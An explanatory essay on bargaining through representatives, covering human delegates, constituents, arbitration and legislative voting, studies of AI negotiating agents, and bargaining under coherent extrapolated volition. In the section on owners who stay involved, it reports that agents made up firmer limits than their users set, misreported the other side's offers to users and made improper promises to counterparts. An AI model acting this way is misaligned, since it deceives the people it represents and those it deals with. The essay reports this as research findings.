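Begin, Arafat and Paisley bargained for other people, who could reject any deal they made. Unions and companies also send representatives, and some people now let AI agents haggle for them. Someone who dislikes conflict, or who wants a deal too much, might do better by sending a tougher representative.

### A seller who cannot lower the price

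Suppose the woman selling her car sends her brother to meet the buyer, tells him to take nothing under $6,500, and boards a long flight. The buyer offers $5,500. The brother may like the buyer and think $6,500 is steep, but he has no authority to accept less. An equivalent car would cost the buyer $7,000, so he pays $6,500. The arrangement is a commitment in Schelling's sense, because the woman can't lower the price while she is on the flight.

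She could get the same result through the way she pays her brother. If he keeps half of anything above $6,400 and has to make up any shortfall, he will refuse $5,500, even though she would gladly have taken it.

Either arrangement works only if the other side knows about it and believes it will hold, as with the bet Schelling's house buyer made. She also risks losing a good sale. If a buyer can afford only $6,000, her brother will send him away and she will be left with the dealer's $2,000.

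*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tested delegates in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a way to divide some money and a responder either accepts it or leaves them both with nothing. Proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer for them, whether they had to use one or chose to. Commitment doesn't explain this, because a proposer's offer is final with or without a delegate. One possible reason is that responders are less willing to refuse a low offer when refusing also hurts the delegate.

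Delegates did not help responders in the same way. When the proposer could not observe the responder's arrangement with the delegate, a responder who used one got less, because proposers thought the delegate would be readier to accept a tough offer. Secretly ordering a delegate to be firm does not help the responder if the proposer expects the delegate to give in.

Delegates can also make an offer more generous. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (2015), Choy, Hamman and colleagues required proposers to hire one of several agents competing for the work. The agents offered responders significantly more than proposers did when they made their own offers. Choy and colleagues think the difference from earlier results depends on responders' power to reject an offer and on the agents' contracts. For example, an agent who is paid only if the responder accepts has a good reason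 to avoid a low offer.

A better share is worth less if more talks fail. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) noted in *Bargaining through agents* that people who bargain face to face in a laboratory nearly always find the available gains, while bargaining outside it often breaks down. They suggested that this is because agents do much of the bargaining outside the laboratory. When they added agents to their experiment, the two sides wasted substantially more of what they could have gained.

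### When the people back home are watching

A representative also has to answer to the people he represents. McGraw Hill's summary of a textbook chapter on negotiation advises negotiators who want to limit their concessions to bargain in view of their constituents, since the other side will recognise that their position is hard to change. It advises negotiators who want both sides to concede to keep constituents from seeing the talks.

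Peter Carnevale, Dean Pruitt and Scott Britton found in 1979 that negotiators behaved more contentiously when their constituents were watching, and that the two sides together got less from the deal.

Constituents rarely agree, so a representative has to decide whom to listen to. Steinel and colleagues (2009), in *When constituencies speak in multiple tongues*, had people sell on behalf of a group that contained both hawks, who wanted tough bargaining, and doves, who wanted cooperation. In three experiments, a minority of hawks was enough to make the representative competitive. Representatives became more conciliatory only when every constituent asked for cooperation.

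Representatives behaved the same way whether the group would approve the deal by majority vote or had to be unanimous, so the minority's power to veto a deal was not the reason. Steinel and colleagues conclude that representatives give hawkish messages more weight. Status can add to this effect. Aaldering and De Dreu (2012), in *Why hawks fly higher than doves*, found that a hawkish minority with high status led to agreements as poor as those a hawkish majority produced.

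Those agreements were poor because the parties missed trades that would have helped both. Aaldering and Ten Velden (2018), in *How representatives with a dovish constituency reach higher individual and joint outcomes*, found that when there were several issues to trade, representatives of doves got better results both for their own side and jointly. However, both representatives in each pair had the same kind of constituency, so the study didn't test how representatives of doves do against representatives of hawks.

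Two later experiments at a Western European university tested both kinds of pairing. Students represented a union or management in talks over a new employment contract, after reading hawkish or dovish messages that supposedly came from their own side. The table shows average points for a contract that allowed useful trades. Each cell lists the row representative's points first.

| | Other side represents doves | Other side represents hawks |
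|---|---|---|
| **Represents doves** | 673, 673 | 576, 764 |
| **Represents hawks** | 764, 576 | 634, 634 |

On these figures, a group does better by being hawkish whatever the other side does, yet two hawkish groups earn less than two dovish ones. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is worse than Chicken in one respect, because even a group that knows it is facing hawks has no reason to soften.

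That result depends on how many points a failed negotiation is worth. The researchers credited each side with 495 points for an impasse, not far below what a dove got from a deal with a hawk. Of the 93 pairs that were all-hawk or all-dove, 13 all-hawk pairs and 4 all-dove pairs failed to agree, as did 14 of the 110 mixed pairs. If an impasse were worth nothing, a hawk facing a hawk would average just under 500 points and a dove facing a hawk about 513. The best reply to a hawk would then be a dove, and the game would be Chicken again.

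The figures in the table come from two separate samples. The hawks' advantage in the mixed pairs was only borderline significant (p = 0.053). The advantage was much clearer when the same pairs negotiated a contract in which one side's gain was the other's loss. In that negotiation, the hawks' representatives averaged 651 points and the doves' averaged 507.

A group that wants to avoid this trap could put less pressure on its representative to please it. In a related experiment, people bargained less competitively if they learned that pleasing their clients was not very important, whichever kind of client they had. But groups may prefer representatives who bargain hard. PsyPost (2016) reports research from the Max Planck Society and Harvard in which people tended to choose representatives who used extortion strategies. In game theory, such a strategy gives the other side just enough to make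 cooperating worthwhile and keeps the larger share. The researchers blame this preference for repeated failures in negotiations such as climate talks.

Hawks can also help without doing the negotiating. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* argues that a dovish leader with a hawkish opposition at home gets better terms, because a foreign government would rather deal with him again than with his likely successor and so has a reason to concede enough to keep him in office. This works only if the other side concedes in time. In Northern Ireland, the IRA did not put any weapons beyond use until Trimble had resigned, and voters later replaced his party with Paisley's.

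### Warm and dominant AI agents

An AI agent works from written instructions, called a prompt, which researchers can read, change and reuse in thousands of negotiations.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent negotiated with every other, about 120,000 times in total, over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. Another AI model then scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests).

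Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents reached more deals. When only closed deals were counted, warm agents earned fewer points than colder agents in the talks over the lease and the job. But they earned more when failed negotiations were included, because fewer of their negotiations failed. Dominant agents earned more points when they reached a deal, but the two sides created less total value. Dominance had no significant effect on the other outcomes, including the chance of a deal.

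The prompt with the best combined results instructed its agent to prepare at length before speaking by working out its limits, its priorities and what the other side probably wanted. The agent reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of its competitors. Counterparts also rated dealing with it highly. Preparation may therefore matter more than manner, but this evidence comes from a single prompt.

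The competitors wrote their own prompts, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways that affected the results. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that much more capable ones have since replaced, and Vaccaro and Curhan warn that an agent's personality may come out differently in different models. They also note that the value of warmth or dominance probably depends on the counterpart's personality, and propose testing every pairing of personalities.

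### Agents told to be angry

Anger wins concessions from people under some conditions, so an owner might want an angry agent. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) gave buyer and seller agents one of five emotions, or none, and had them haggle over 350 real consumer products. The newest of the five models they used was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so all of them are now old.

In half of the runs, the buyer's budget was 20% below what the product had cost the seller, which left no bargaining zone. Agents that followed their instructions would therefore have reached a deal in at most half of all runs. The table shows how buyers did across all runs. The last column multiplies the deal rate by the average discount, which gives the expected gain for a buyer who could otherwise pay the full retail price.

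| Buyer's emotion | Deals reached | Average discount if there was a deal | Expected discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| None | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Anger | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fearful buyers got the largest discounts, but in so few deals that happy buyers did almost five times as well overall.

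Sellers lowered their prices nearly three times as fast per round for angry buyers as for happy ones. This resembles van Kleef's finding that people concede more to an angry buyer, but talks with angry buyers were less than half as long, so the average may mostly reflect large early price cuts. Only the buyer could accept or reject a price, and angry buyers ended 87% of their negotiations by rejecting the seller's offer.

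This failure differs from the one in experiments with people, where anger sometimes drives the other side away. Van Kleef's angry buyer followed a fixed series of offers, so its anger could not affect its decisions. The agents in this experiment had to act angry and judge offers at the same time, and the instruction to act angry seems to have ruined their judgment. Agents given only the name of the emotion, without advice on how to express it, showed much the same pattern. An owner who wants an agent to sound angry may get one that refuses good deals.

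### Tone and demand in a real market

Unlike those agents, the ones in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) represented real people with things to sell. The AI company had its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging system for a week without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

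Some employees wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others wanted them to be aggressive. One told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude identify the aggressive instructions in the interviews, and compared results across the real market and three simulated copies of it.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, aggressive instructions added only about $1, a difference that could easily be chance. They also had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid.

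The comparison separates two instructions an owner gives an agent, what price to ask and how to ask for it. People who want tough representation often demand both, so an observer who saw only the sale prices might credit the manner. In Project Deal, nearly all of the aggressive sellers' advantage was associated with the asking price. That fits the experiments with people in which a higher opening demand raised the final price. However, Anthropic did not assign asking prices at random, and employees with better things to sell probably asked for more, so the $6 may partly reflect the quality of the goods.

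The finding that manner had no effect is also less certain than it sounds. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than others, but the reported p-value of 0.778 implies a margin of error of almost $4 either way. The data are therefore compatible with a saving of $3, on items that cost only $20 on average. Anthropic notes some tension between its result and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

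Poor instruction-following is an unlikely explanation, because when one employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, Claude stayed in character throughout.

A better model made a clearer difference than an aggressive prompt. In two of the simulated markets, Anthropic randomly gave some employees Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The employees did not seem to notice, since they rated the two models' deals as equally fair. People may therefore be poor judges of how well an agent has represented them, and could keep asking for an aggressive agent that doesn't get them a better deal.

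### An owner who stays involved

In Project Deal, the owners left after giving their instructions. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the owner stays. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models from four companies in seven games, including the sale of a used car, the ultimatum game and the division of camping supplies.

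In half of the runs, each agent read a description of its user's preferences and bargained alone. In the other half, one side's agent also had a user, played by the model GPT-5.6 Terra, while the other side's agent still bargained alone. The agent with a user talked to it before the negotiation, could consult it along the way, and needed its consent to any deal.

Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average, counting failed talks. They opened with more ambitious offers in some of the games, made smaller concessions in six of the seven, and held out longer, making an average of 5.0 offers instead of 2.9. The gain was 36% in a simple sale and 26% in the ultimatum game. There was no reliable gain in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where both sides can profit from trades.

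The 13.7% advantage was also measured against a side that had no user. In the simple sale and the ultimatum game, the two sides divide a fixed sum, so unless more talks succeed, one side can gain only what the other loses. If everyone had an involved user, most of the advantage in those games would disappear.

Pan and colleagues then looked at "preference hardening", in which an agent presents its user's preference as a fixed requirement. This happened in 2.92% of runs without a user and 17.35% of runs with one. In one case, the user called a price "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent against making up a tighter limit, but the agent still told the other side that the price was "non-negotiable".

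Hardening the user's preferences had little connection with the payout. The correlation was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.39 for an ambitious opening offer. These are only correlations, and agents might harden preferences more often when talks are already going badly, which would hide some benefit. Still, the pattern resembles the one in Project Deal, where the number an agent asked for had more to do with the result than how firmly it asked.

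To find out which part of the user's involvement mattered, Pan and colleagues tested a passive user that answered every message with a neutral line such as "I'll leave it to you". The gain vanished (−0.3%). When the user gave real guidance before the talks and then turned passive, the gain was 7.0%, about half of the full effect. Agents therefore got better payouts because of what users told them, not because they had someone to report to.

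The user's power to refuse a deal does not explain most of the gain either. In further runs with four of the models, agents with a normal user earned 24.0% more than agents with none. When Pan and colleagues removed the user's right to approve the final deal, the gain was still 22.5%. If users had helped mainly by limiting what their agents could accept, as the sister limited her brother, the gain should have shrunk much more.

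A passive user did affect honesty. Agents misled an active user at least once in 14.3% of runs and a passive user in 8.6%, for example by misreporting the other side's offer. They also made inaccurate claims or improper promises to the other side in 5.5% of runs with an active user, 3.7% with a passive user and 2.6% with no user. This misconduct brought no measurable advantage. The presence and attitudes of human constituents can likewise make a representative more willing to act unethically.

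The users were models with exact preferences, whereas real people are vaguer and change their minds. Pan and colleagues tried two other models as users in two of the games, and average payout and misconduct still rose with both, so the results do not depend on one simulated personality. They may, however, depend on how patiently a simulated user answers questions.

### What trading goods leaves out

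Every game these agents played assigned points or dollars to each outcome, so the researchers knew how much a demand was worth even when an agent called it non-negotiable. Someone who holds a value sacred refuses to put a number on it. An agent bargaining for that person could not simply look for the highest total, and the studies don't show what it would do instead.

A cash offer for a bicycle is a routine trade-off, so nobody in these markets could take offence at one as the settlers and refugees did when researchers proposed to pay for land or the right of return. An agent that learned to close deals by adding a little money might do harm in a dispute over values, and tests that use bicycles and camping supplies would not reveal this.

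An impasse also did little harm. If two agents could not agree on a price, the seller kept the bike and the buyer kept the money. But people who disagree about values often have to go on living under the same rules, so if they reach no agreement, they get the default outcome even if they dislike it. The experiments with hawks and doves suggest that whether it makes sense to send a hawk can depend on how bad an impasse would be.

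Preference hardening would also be harder to catch. Pan and colleagues could detect it because they had the users' instructions. Suppose a woman tells her agent that she would like her town to keep its church bells, but cares more about stopping lorries at night. If the agent declares the bells non-negotiable, the other side can't check that against her instructions, and she may miss a deal she would have welcomed, in which she gives up the bells for quieter roads.

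## How do extreme positions fare when a third party or a group decides?

If the woman and her neighbours can't agree about the bells and the lorries, an arbitrator could rule on the dispute, or the town council could vote on it. Whether an extreme demand succeeds then depends heavily on the rule for turning stated positions into a decision.

### Averages and medians

Suppose five councillors each name a sum between £0 and £100,000 to spend on quieter roads, and the council spends the average. Four want to spend £40,000 and the fifth wants to spend £60,000. If everyone is honest, the council spends £44,000. If the fifth says £100,000 instead, it spends £52,000, which is closer to what she wants.

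If the council instead spends the median, the middle figure when all five are ranked, it spends 40 whether she says 60 or 100. Even when the other figures are more spread out, she can move the median only by naming a figure on the other side of it, which moves it away from what she wants.

When a group averages its members' stated positions, exaggerating works less well if the others respond. Once the fifth councillor says 100, the other four can bring the average back to 40 by each saying 25. The council then spends what most of its members wanted, but all five have lied, and any who had stayed honest would have lost influence.

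In a large population, one person's exaggeration hardly matters. Among 1,000 people, one person overstating by 40 moves the average by 0.04. But if a fifth of them overstate by that much, the average moves by 8, as in the council.

The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that some rules for choosing a point on a line never reward lying if each person has one favourite point and likes other points less the farther they are from it. The legal scholar Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, extends this to rules that combine ranges, such as how far left or right a statement can lean before people find it unacceptable. Suppose three people accept the ranges 1 to 6, 2 to 3, and 4 to 5. Taking the median of each end gives 2 to 5. Averaging each end gives about 2.3 to 4.7, but the third person can raise the upper limit to 5, where they want it, by claiming to accept anything up to 6. Miller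 proves that every averaging rule that treats everyone alike can reward this kind of lie.

One of his examples is an AI developer who asks evaluators whether a language model's answers lean too far to the left or right. If the developer averages the evaluators' limits, an evaluator can shift the result by overstating their own.

A rule that never rewards lying can still give sincere extremists a lot of power. One of Miller's rules allows anything that at least one person allows. In the example, this gives a range of 1 to 6, so the most tolerant person sets both limits. The median can give sincere extremists too little power. The council still spends 40 even if the fifth councillor lives beside the road and can't sleep.

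### Do people and AI agents misreport?

Some useful evidence comes from matching rules, which assign people to schools or jobs using ranked lists of preferences. Under the Boston rule, each school first admits students who ranked it first, and those places are final. A student who lists a popular school first and is rejected may find that her second choice is already full, so she may do better by listing a safer school first. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reviews experiments in which many people misreported their preferences under this rule, though often not in the way that would have helped them most. People can gain under the Boston rule by asking for less than they want, so misreporting doesn't always mean exaggerating.

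People also misreport when it can't help them. Under a rule called deferred acceptance, schools hold places provisionally until every application is settled, so a student loses nothing by applying to her favourite school first. In the experiments that Hoshino and colleagues review, only about 30% to 70% of people reported honestly under this rule. If a town switched from averages to medians, residents might therefore still exaggerate their demands, even though nobody could gain from it.

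Hoshino and colleagues then tested the rules with AI agents. Five agents ranked five companies, high schools or nurseries, knowing everyone's preferences and how the rule worked. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken both. The agents reported their preferences honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments, both under deferred acceptance and under a modified version in which lying can sometimes get an agent a better result.

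But the agents sometimes misreported their preferences even under a rule that never rewards lying. The rule, called top trading cycles, in effect lets applicants swap their priorities at different schools. If all the applicants are honest, the result is always efficient, meaning that no applicant could do better without another doing worse. Yet in some versions of the job market, fewer than half of the results were efficient, so at least one agent must have misreported in most of those trials. Under another rule, in which each agent in a random order got the highest remaining choice on its list, at least 99% of results were efficient. Agents may therefore misreport because they misunderstand a rule, as people do, and not only because they see an advantage in lying.

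### Do arbitrators split the difference?

An arbitrator makes a binding decision when two sides can't agree. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can choose any outcome. If arbitrators chose the midpoint between the last offers, a union and an employer would face the same incentive as the councillors did under averaging. Both would have reason to hold extreme positions and wait for the arbitrator, a danger known as the chilling effect.

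Several American states and Major League Baseball adopted final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's last offer. An extreme offer is then likely to lose to a more reasonable one.

Farber and Bazerman (1984), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, tested whether arbitrators split the difference. They sent 25 invented wage disputes to professional arbitrators, 64 of whom returned usable answers, giving 1,522 decisions. Each case gave both sides' offers and facts such as inflation, local wages and the company's finances. In one, workers at a radio company faced 11% inflation, and similar contracts gave raises of about 8%. Management offered 1.4% and the union demanded 13.2%. The arbitrators stated the raise they would award if free to choose, then which side's offer they would pick under final-offer rules.

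Because Farber and Bazerman varied the offers separately from the facts, they could estimate how much each mattered. In conventional arbitration, the award was roughly

wF + (1 − w)M

where F is the raise that the facts support, M is a point between the two offers, and w is the weight on the facts. Arbitrators gave the facts most of the weight, and w rose as the offers moved farther apart. Under final-offer rules, they chose the offer closer to F.

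The table shows what this means for a union when the facts support a raise of 5% and management offers 4%. The weights in the third column (0.6, 0.8 and 1) are invented for illustration.

| Union's demand | Award if the arbitrator splits the difference | Award if the facts count more as the gap widens | Award if the arbitrator must choose one offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6% | 5.4% | 4% |
| 12% | 8% | 5.6% | 4% |
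| 16% | 10% | 5% | 4% |

If the arbitrator splits the difference, the union gains from every increase in its demand. If the arbitrator also considers the facts, asking for 12% instead of 8% gains the union very little, and asking for 16% leaves it worse off than asking for 8%. Under final-offer rules, the union would have done best by asking for just under 6%, because that is still closer to 5% than management's offer is.

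Bazerman and Farber similarly conclude in *Arbitrator Decision Making* that the parties' offers can influence an award to some extent, but that this influence weakens as the offers move apart.

Asking for too little is also risky. About a quarter of the conventional awards exactly matched one side's offer. This seems to have happened mostly when both offers were above what the facts supported, or both were below it, and the arbitrator was reluctant to go outside the range between them. A union that asks for 6% when the facts support 9% may therefore get only 6%.

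Arbitrators also have a professional reason not to reward extreme demands. In New Jersey's police and fire disputes, for example, the two sides receive a list of seven arbitrators and each strikes out three, so an arbitrator who wants more work needs a reputation for fairness with both unions and employers.

The cases were hypothetical, and only about one in nine of the arbitrators who received them gave usable answers. The arbitrators also knew all the relevant facts. An arbitrator judging how much a church bell means to someone has fewer facts to check a claim against, and may have to rely more on what each side says.

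### Why arbitration can still discourage agreement

Even if an extreme demand has no effect on the award, the prospect of arbitration can make people less willing to settle. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) had people bargain with and without arbitration. The experimenters drew the arbitrator's idea of a fair award at random from the same distribution under every system. Disputes were much rarer without arbitration, when both sides lost everything if they failed to agree. They were also rarer when conventional awards were harder to predict, which makes arbitration riskier.

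Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, ran a simpler version with 25 pairs of students in each of two conditions. In each of twelve rounds, a pair divided 100 chips worth 24 cents each. Both students proposed a division, and if the proposals didn't match, each chose whether to accept the other's or insist on their own. If both insisted, they got nothing in one condition, while in the other an arbitrator gave both the same number of chips, 45 each on average and never more than 50.

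| | Disputes, rounds 1–6 | Disputes, rounds 7–12 | Average total for the pair, rounds 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitration | 18% | 7% | 93 chips |
| Arbitration | 37% | 22% | 98 chips |

The last column assumes that every agreement divided all 100 chips. Arbitration made people more stubborn, and pairs with an arbitrator had about three times as many disputes in the later rounds. They still ended up with slightly more chips than pairs without one because they lost about 10 chips per dispute instead of 100.

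Pairs also learned from disputes to moderate their demands, but they learned more slowly with an arbitrator. Bolton and Katok call this a narcotic effect, because people take longer to learn to settle on their own when they have an arbitrator.

The student with the more extreme demand was usually the one who gave way. When the two proposals were close together and there was no arbitrator, the student whose proposal was farther from an equal split insisted on it about 13% of the time, compared with 67% for the other student. With an arbitrator, the figures were 31% and 82%. Most agreements were exactly equal, so the student nearer an equal split may have expected the other to back down.

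Real arbitration can leave the parties worse off than this experiment suggests. When there are several issues, an arbitrator may not know which ones matter most to each side, and both sides have strategic reasons to hide that information. The arbitrator may therefore miss a trade that the parties could have found themselves.

Researchers disagree about whether final-offer arbitration solves the problem. In experiments by Kritikos, about 10% of negotiations failed without arbitration, slightly more failed with final-offer arbitration, and a third failed with conventional arbitration. Ashenfelter and colleagues found at least as many disputes under final-offer as under conventional arbitration. Dickinson (2014) reports in *Alternative dispute resolution* that more recent controlled experiments consistently favour conventional arbitration.

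One reason is optimism, since neither side has much reason to move if both expect the arbitrator to prefer their offer. Dickinson describes experiments in which giving both sides a non-binding recommendation beforehand reduced disputes, even when the recommendation had no effect on the final award. Telling people early what a neutral person considers fair may therefore do more to help them agree than punishing extreme offers later.

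### When a group can leave someone out

A group member who refuses to compromise can block a decision that must be unanimous, but if a majority is enough, the others may be able to go ahead without them. Miller and Vanberg compared the two rules in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* by having groups of three students at Oxford divide £20. Some groups needed all three votes to pass a proposal, and others needed only two. In each round, one student chosen at random proposed a division. If it failed, the money shrank by 10% and they tried again.

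In standard theory, anyone who votes no can expect, on average, a third of the 90% that will be left, or 30% of the original sum. A purely self-interested proposer who needs one other vote should therefore offer about 30% to one person, nothing to the other, and keep 70%. If the proposer needs both votes, they should offer each person about 30% and keep 40%.

The theory also predicts that the first proposal will pass, but in the experiment people often rejected offers. Students were more likely to vote no under unanimity, which led to more costly delay. But unanimity also produced more equal divisions, and everyone received something.

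Unanimity would cause more delay even if people voted the same way under both rules. If each of the two other students accepts a proposal 80% of the time, it passes 96% of the time when one of their votes is enough, but only 64% of the time when both are needed. The students are also more willing to vote no under unanimity, which adds to the delay. A student who holds out under majority rule may be left with nothing, but under unanimity the others can't proceed without her.

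A follow-up study, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), again found more delay under unanimity, in both small and large groups. Larger groups rejected proposals more often under either rule.

A veto is worth even more when only one person has it. Miller and Vanberg describe a 2010 experiment by Kagel and colleagues in which one member of each group of three could block any decision. That member got a larger share, whether or not they made the proposal, but the groups took longer to agree and wasted more money.

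A good fallback can hurt a group member under some decision rules. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2018) gave group members different payoffs if the talks broke down. Under unanimity, members with a high breakdown payoff demanded more, and others offered them more. Under majority rule, they were more likely to be left out, since a proposer who needs only some of the votes has good reason to seek them from members who will accept less. They sometimes earned significantly less than members with a worse fallback.

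The experiment gave people real fallbacks and did not test those who only claimed to have a good one. But the same reasoning applies to a bluff that others believe. Under majority rule, people who think you are hard to satisfy may make a deal with someone else.

### Judging success in the European Union

Governments in the European Union make some decisions unanimously and others by qualified majority, in which the others can outvote a government that objects. The Treaty of Lisbon extended majority voting, partly on the argument that it encourages compromise.

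Political scientists measure how well governments do in the EU's Council, where national ministers negotiate laws, by placing each government's position and the final decision on a scale, often from 0 to 100, and calculating the distance between them. Governments with extreme positions start farther from any likely compromise, so they will usually look unsuccessful by this measure even if they moved the decision a long way.

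The example of the five councillors shows how misleading this can be. When the fifth councillor honestly says 60, the council spends 44, which is 16 below her stated position. When she says 100, it spends 52, which is 48 below her stated position but only 8 below what she wants. A researcher who knew only the stated positions would conclude that exaggerating had hurt her, when it had halved the gap between what she wanted and what the council spent.

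To tell whether an extreme position helped a government, researchers would need to know what the Council would have decided if that government had taken a moderate one. Measuring how far the decision moved towards the government does not show this, because other governments may have wanted the same change.

Experiments suggest that an extreme position helps most when the group needs its holder's consent. It can also help when whoever decides takes stated positions at face value, for example by averaging them. It helps much less when a majority can go ahead without its holder, or when an arbitrator can check the position against the facts.

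## What does the record predict for people whose values an AI would bargain over?

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would do what most existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could, and had better self-knowledge and self-control (Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*). A town can change a poor decision about its church bells a few years later, but CEV would leave much larger decisions to a very powerful AI, perhaps permanently.

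People might still disagree under those conditions. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, did not want a simple majority to decide. He thought that a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one among 60%, and that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. A later version of CEV has people's delegates bargain over disagreements.

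### A parliament of delegates

The bargaining procedure was first meant for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Following an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Newberry and Ord suggest in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) that she imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. The delegates negotiate and then vote. In the version of CEV based on this idea, the delegates represent people instead of theories, and the AI works out what they would agree on.

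The delegates believe that a lottery will decide, so that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, but the option with the most votes actually wins. Newberry and Ord include this deception so that even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her hundred delegates care only about human welfare and favour the pie. The other sixty strongly object to it, and ten of them also strongly object to the clams. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on it.

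If the delegates can't agree, each votes for its own favourite, and they believe that one delegate's vote, chosen at random, will then decide the outcome. Newberry and Ord avoid the term "random dictator" for their method because they expect the delegates to compromise before they vote. But the compromises a delegate will accept depend on what it expects to happen without one.

### An advantage for people who want others harmed

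Thomas Cederborg objected in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) that this default favours people who want others to suffer. He imagines a few fanatics who believe that heretics deserve the worst punishment the AI can devise. The fanatics' delegates will vote for that punishment unless they get a better offer, and everyone else's delegates believe that even a few votes give it some chance of happening. To remove that chance, the other delegates agree to vote for a lesser punishment, which could still be horrific.

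A parliament with only two delegates shows the effect in numbers. Suppose the future is worth 100 to a woman, A, if her delegate wins the draw. It is worth 40 to her if the winner is an ordinary rival, who wants other things but means her no harm, and −200 if the winner is a fanatic. Zero stands for a future in which nobody builds the AI. With even odds, her default against the ordinary rival is worth

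½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70

and her default against the fanatic is worth

½ × 100 + ½ × (−200) = −50

Her delegate would refuse a deal worth 60 from the ordinary rival but accept one worth −40 from the fanatic, even though that deal would leave her worse off than she would have been without the AI. Both opponents have one delegate and the same chance of winning, so the fanatic gets better terms only because he wants her to suffer. He could also offer to drop the punishment in return for a larger share of resources, and the worse the punishment, the larger the share she would give him.

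Under Newberry and Ord's method, delegates will make concessions to keep options they dread out of the lottery. Newberry and Ord consider this willingness an advantage, but the fanatics Cederborg describes benefit from it.

One reply is that true fanatics are rare, so their votes would count for little. In a parliament of billions, A's own chance of winning is negligible. If f is the fanatics' share of the delegates and H is the harm they would do her, her default is worth about

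40(1 − f) − Hf

When H is 200, the reply holds up well. If 1% of the delegates are fanatics, her default falls only from 40 to 37.6, and it stays positive until they make up a sixth of the parliament. But if H is 4,000, 1% is enough to push it below zero, and if H is 40,000, 0.1% is enough. So the reply depends on a limit to the harm, and Cederborg thinks the only limit is what a very capable AI could think up. Some people doubt that the possible harm would exceed the possible good by so much, because an AI might be able to create happiness about as intense as the worst suffering. Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's objection in 2023 and called it more than sufficient reason not to use a random dictator as the default.

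Cederborg's fanatics are sincere. Someone else might try to adopt their values for leverage, but pretending would gain him nothing if the AI could tell. If he really came to want others punished, his delegate would bargain for punishment instead of what he had wanted before. By his old standards, he would come out ahead only if his delegate gave up the punishment in exchange for something he had valued all along.

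### How the setting differs from human bargaining

The table compares the simulated parliament with the negotiations that researchers have studied.

| Feature | Human negotiations | Simulated parliament | Effect on toughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others see who is sincere? | Rarely | Possibly, if the AI can examine people's minds | Pays less for bluffers, more for the sincere |
| One bargain or many? | Often many, with the same people | One, with everyone at once | Probably pays more |
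| How many issues? | One in most experiments | All of them | Pays less |
| Outside options | Often available | None; the default is a lottery | Pays more for people who want others harmed |
| Who can block a decision? | Depends on the rule | Nobody, but every vote seems to have a chance | Pays more than under majority rule, less than under unanimity |
| Can anger or retaliation follow? | Yes | Probably not, once the AI has acted | Pays more |

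Human bargainers have to guess who is bluffing. Yudkowsky imagined that an AI might have a complete readout of a person's brain-state, which would leave little room for a bluff. It would also help people who really can't give way, because everyone could see their delegate's limits. Schelling's house buyer, by contrast, could lose the house if the seller doubted his bet.

Cederborg assumes that the parliament votes only once, to choose which successor AI to build, because a parliament that votes on a series of decisions separately can contradict itself. It might prefer one AI to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. With only one vote, the others can't punish a difficult delegate in later bargains.

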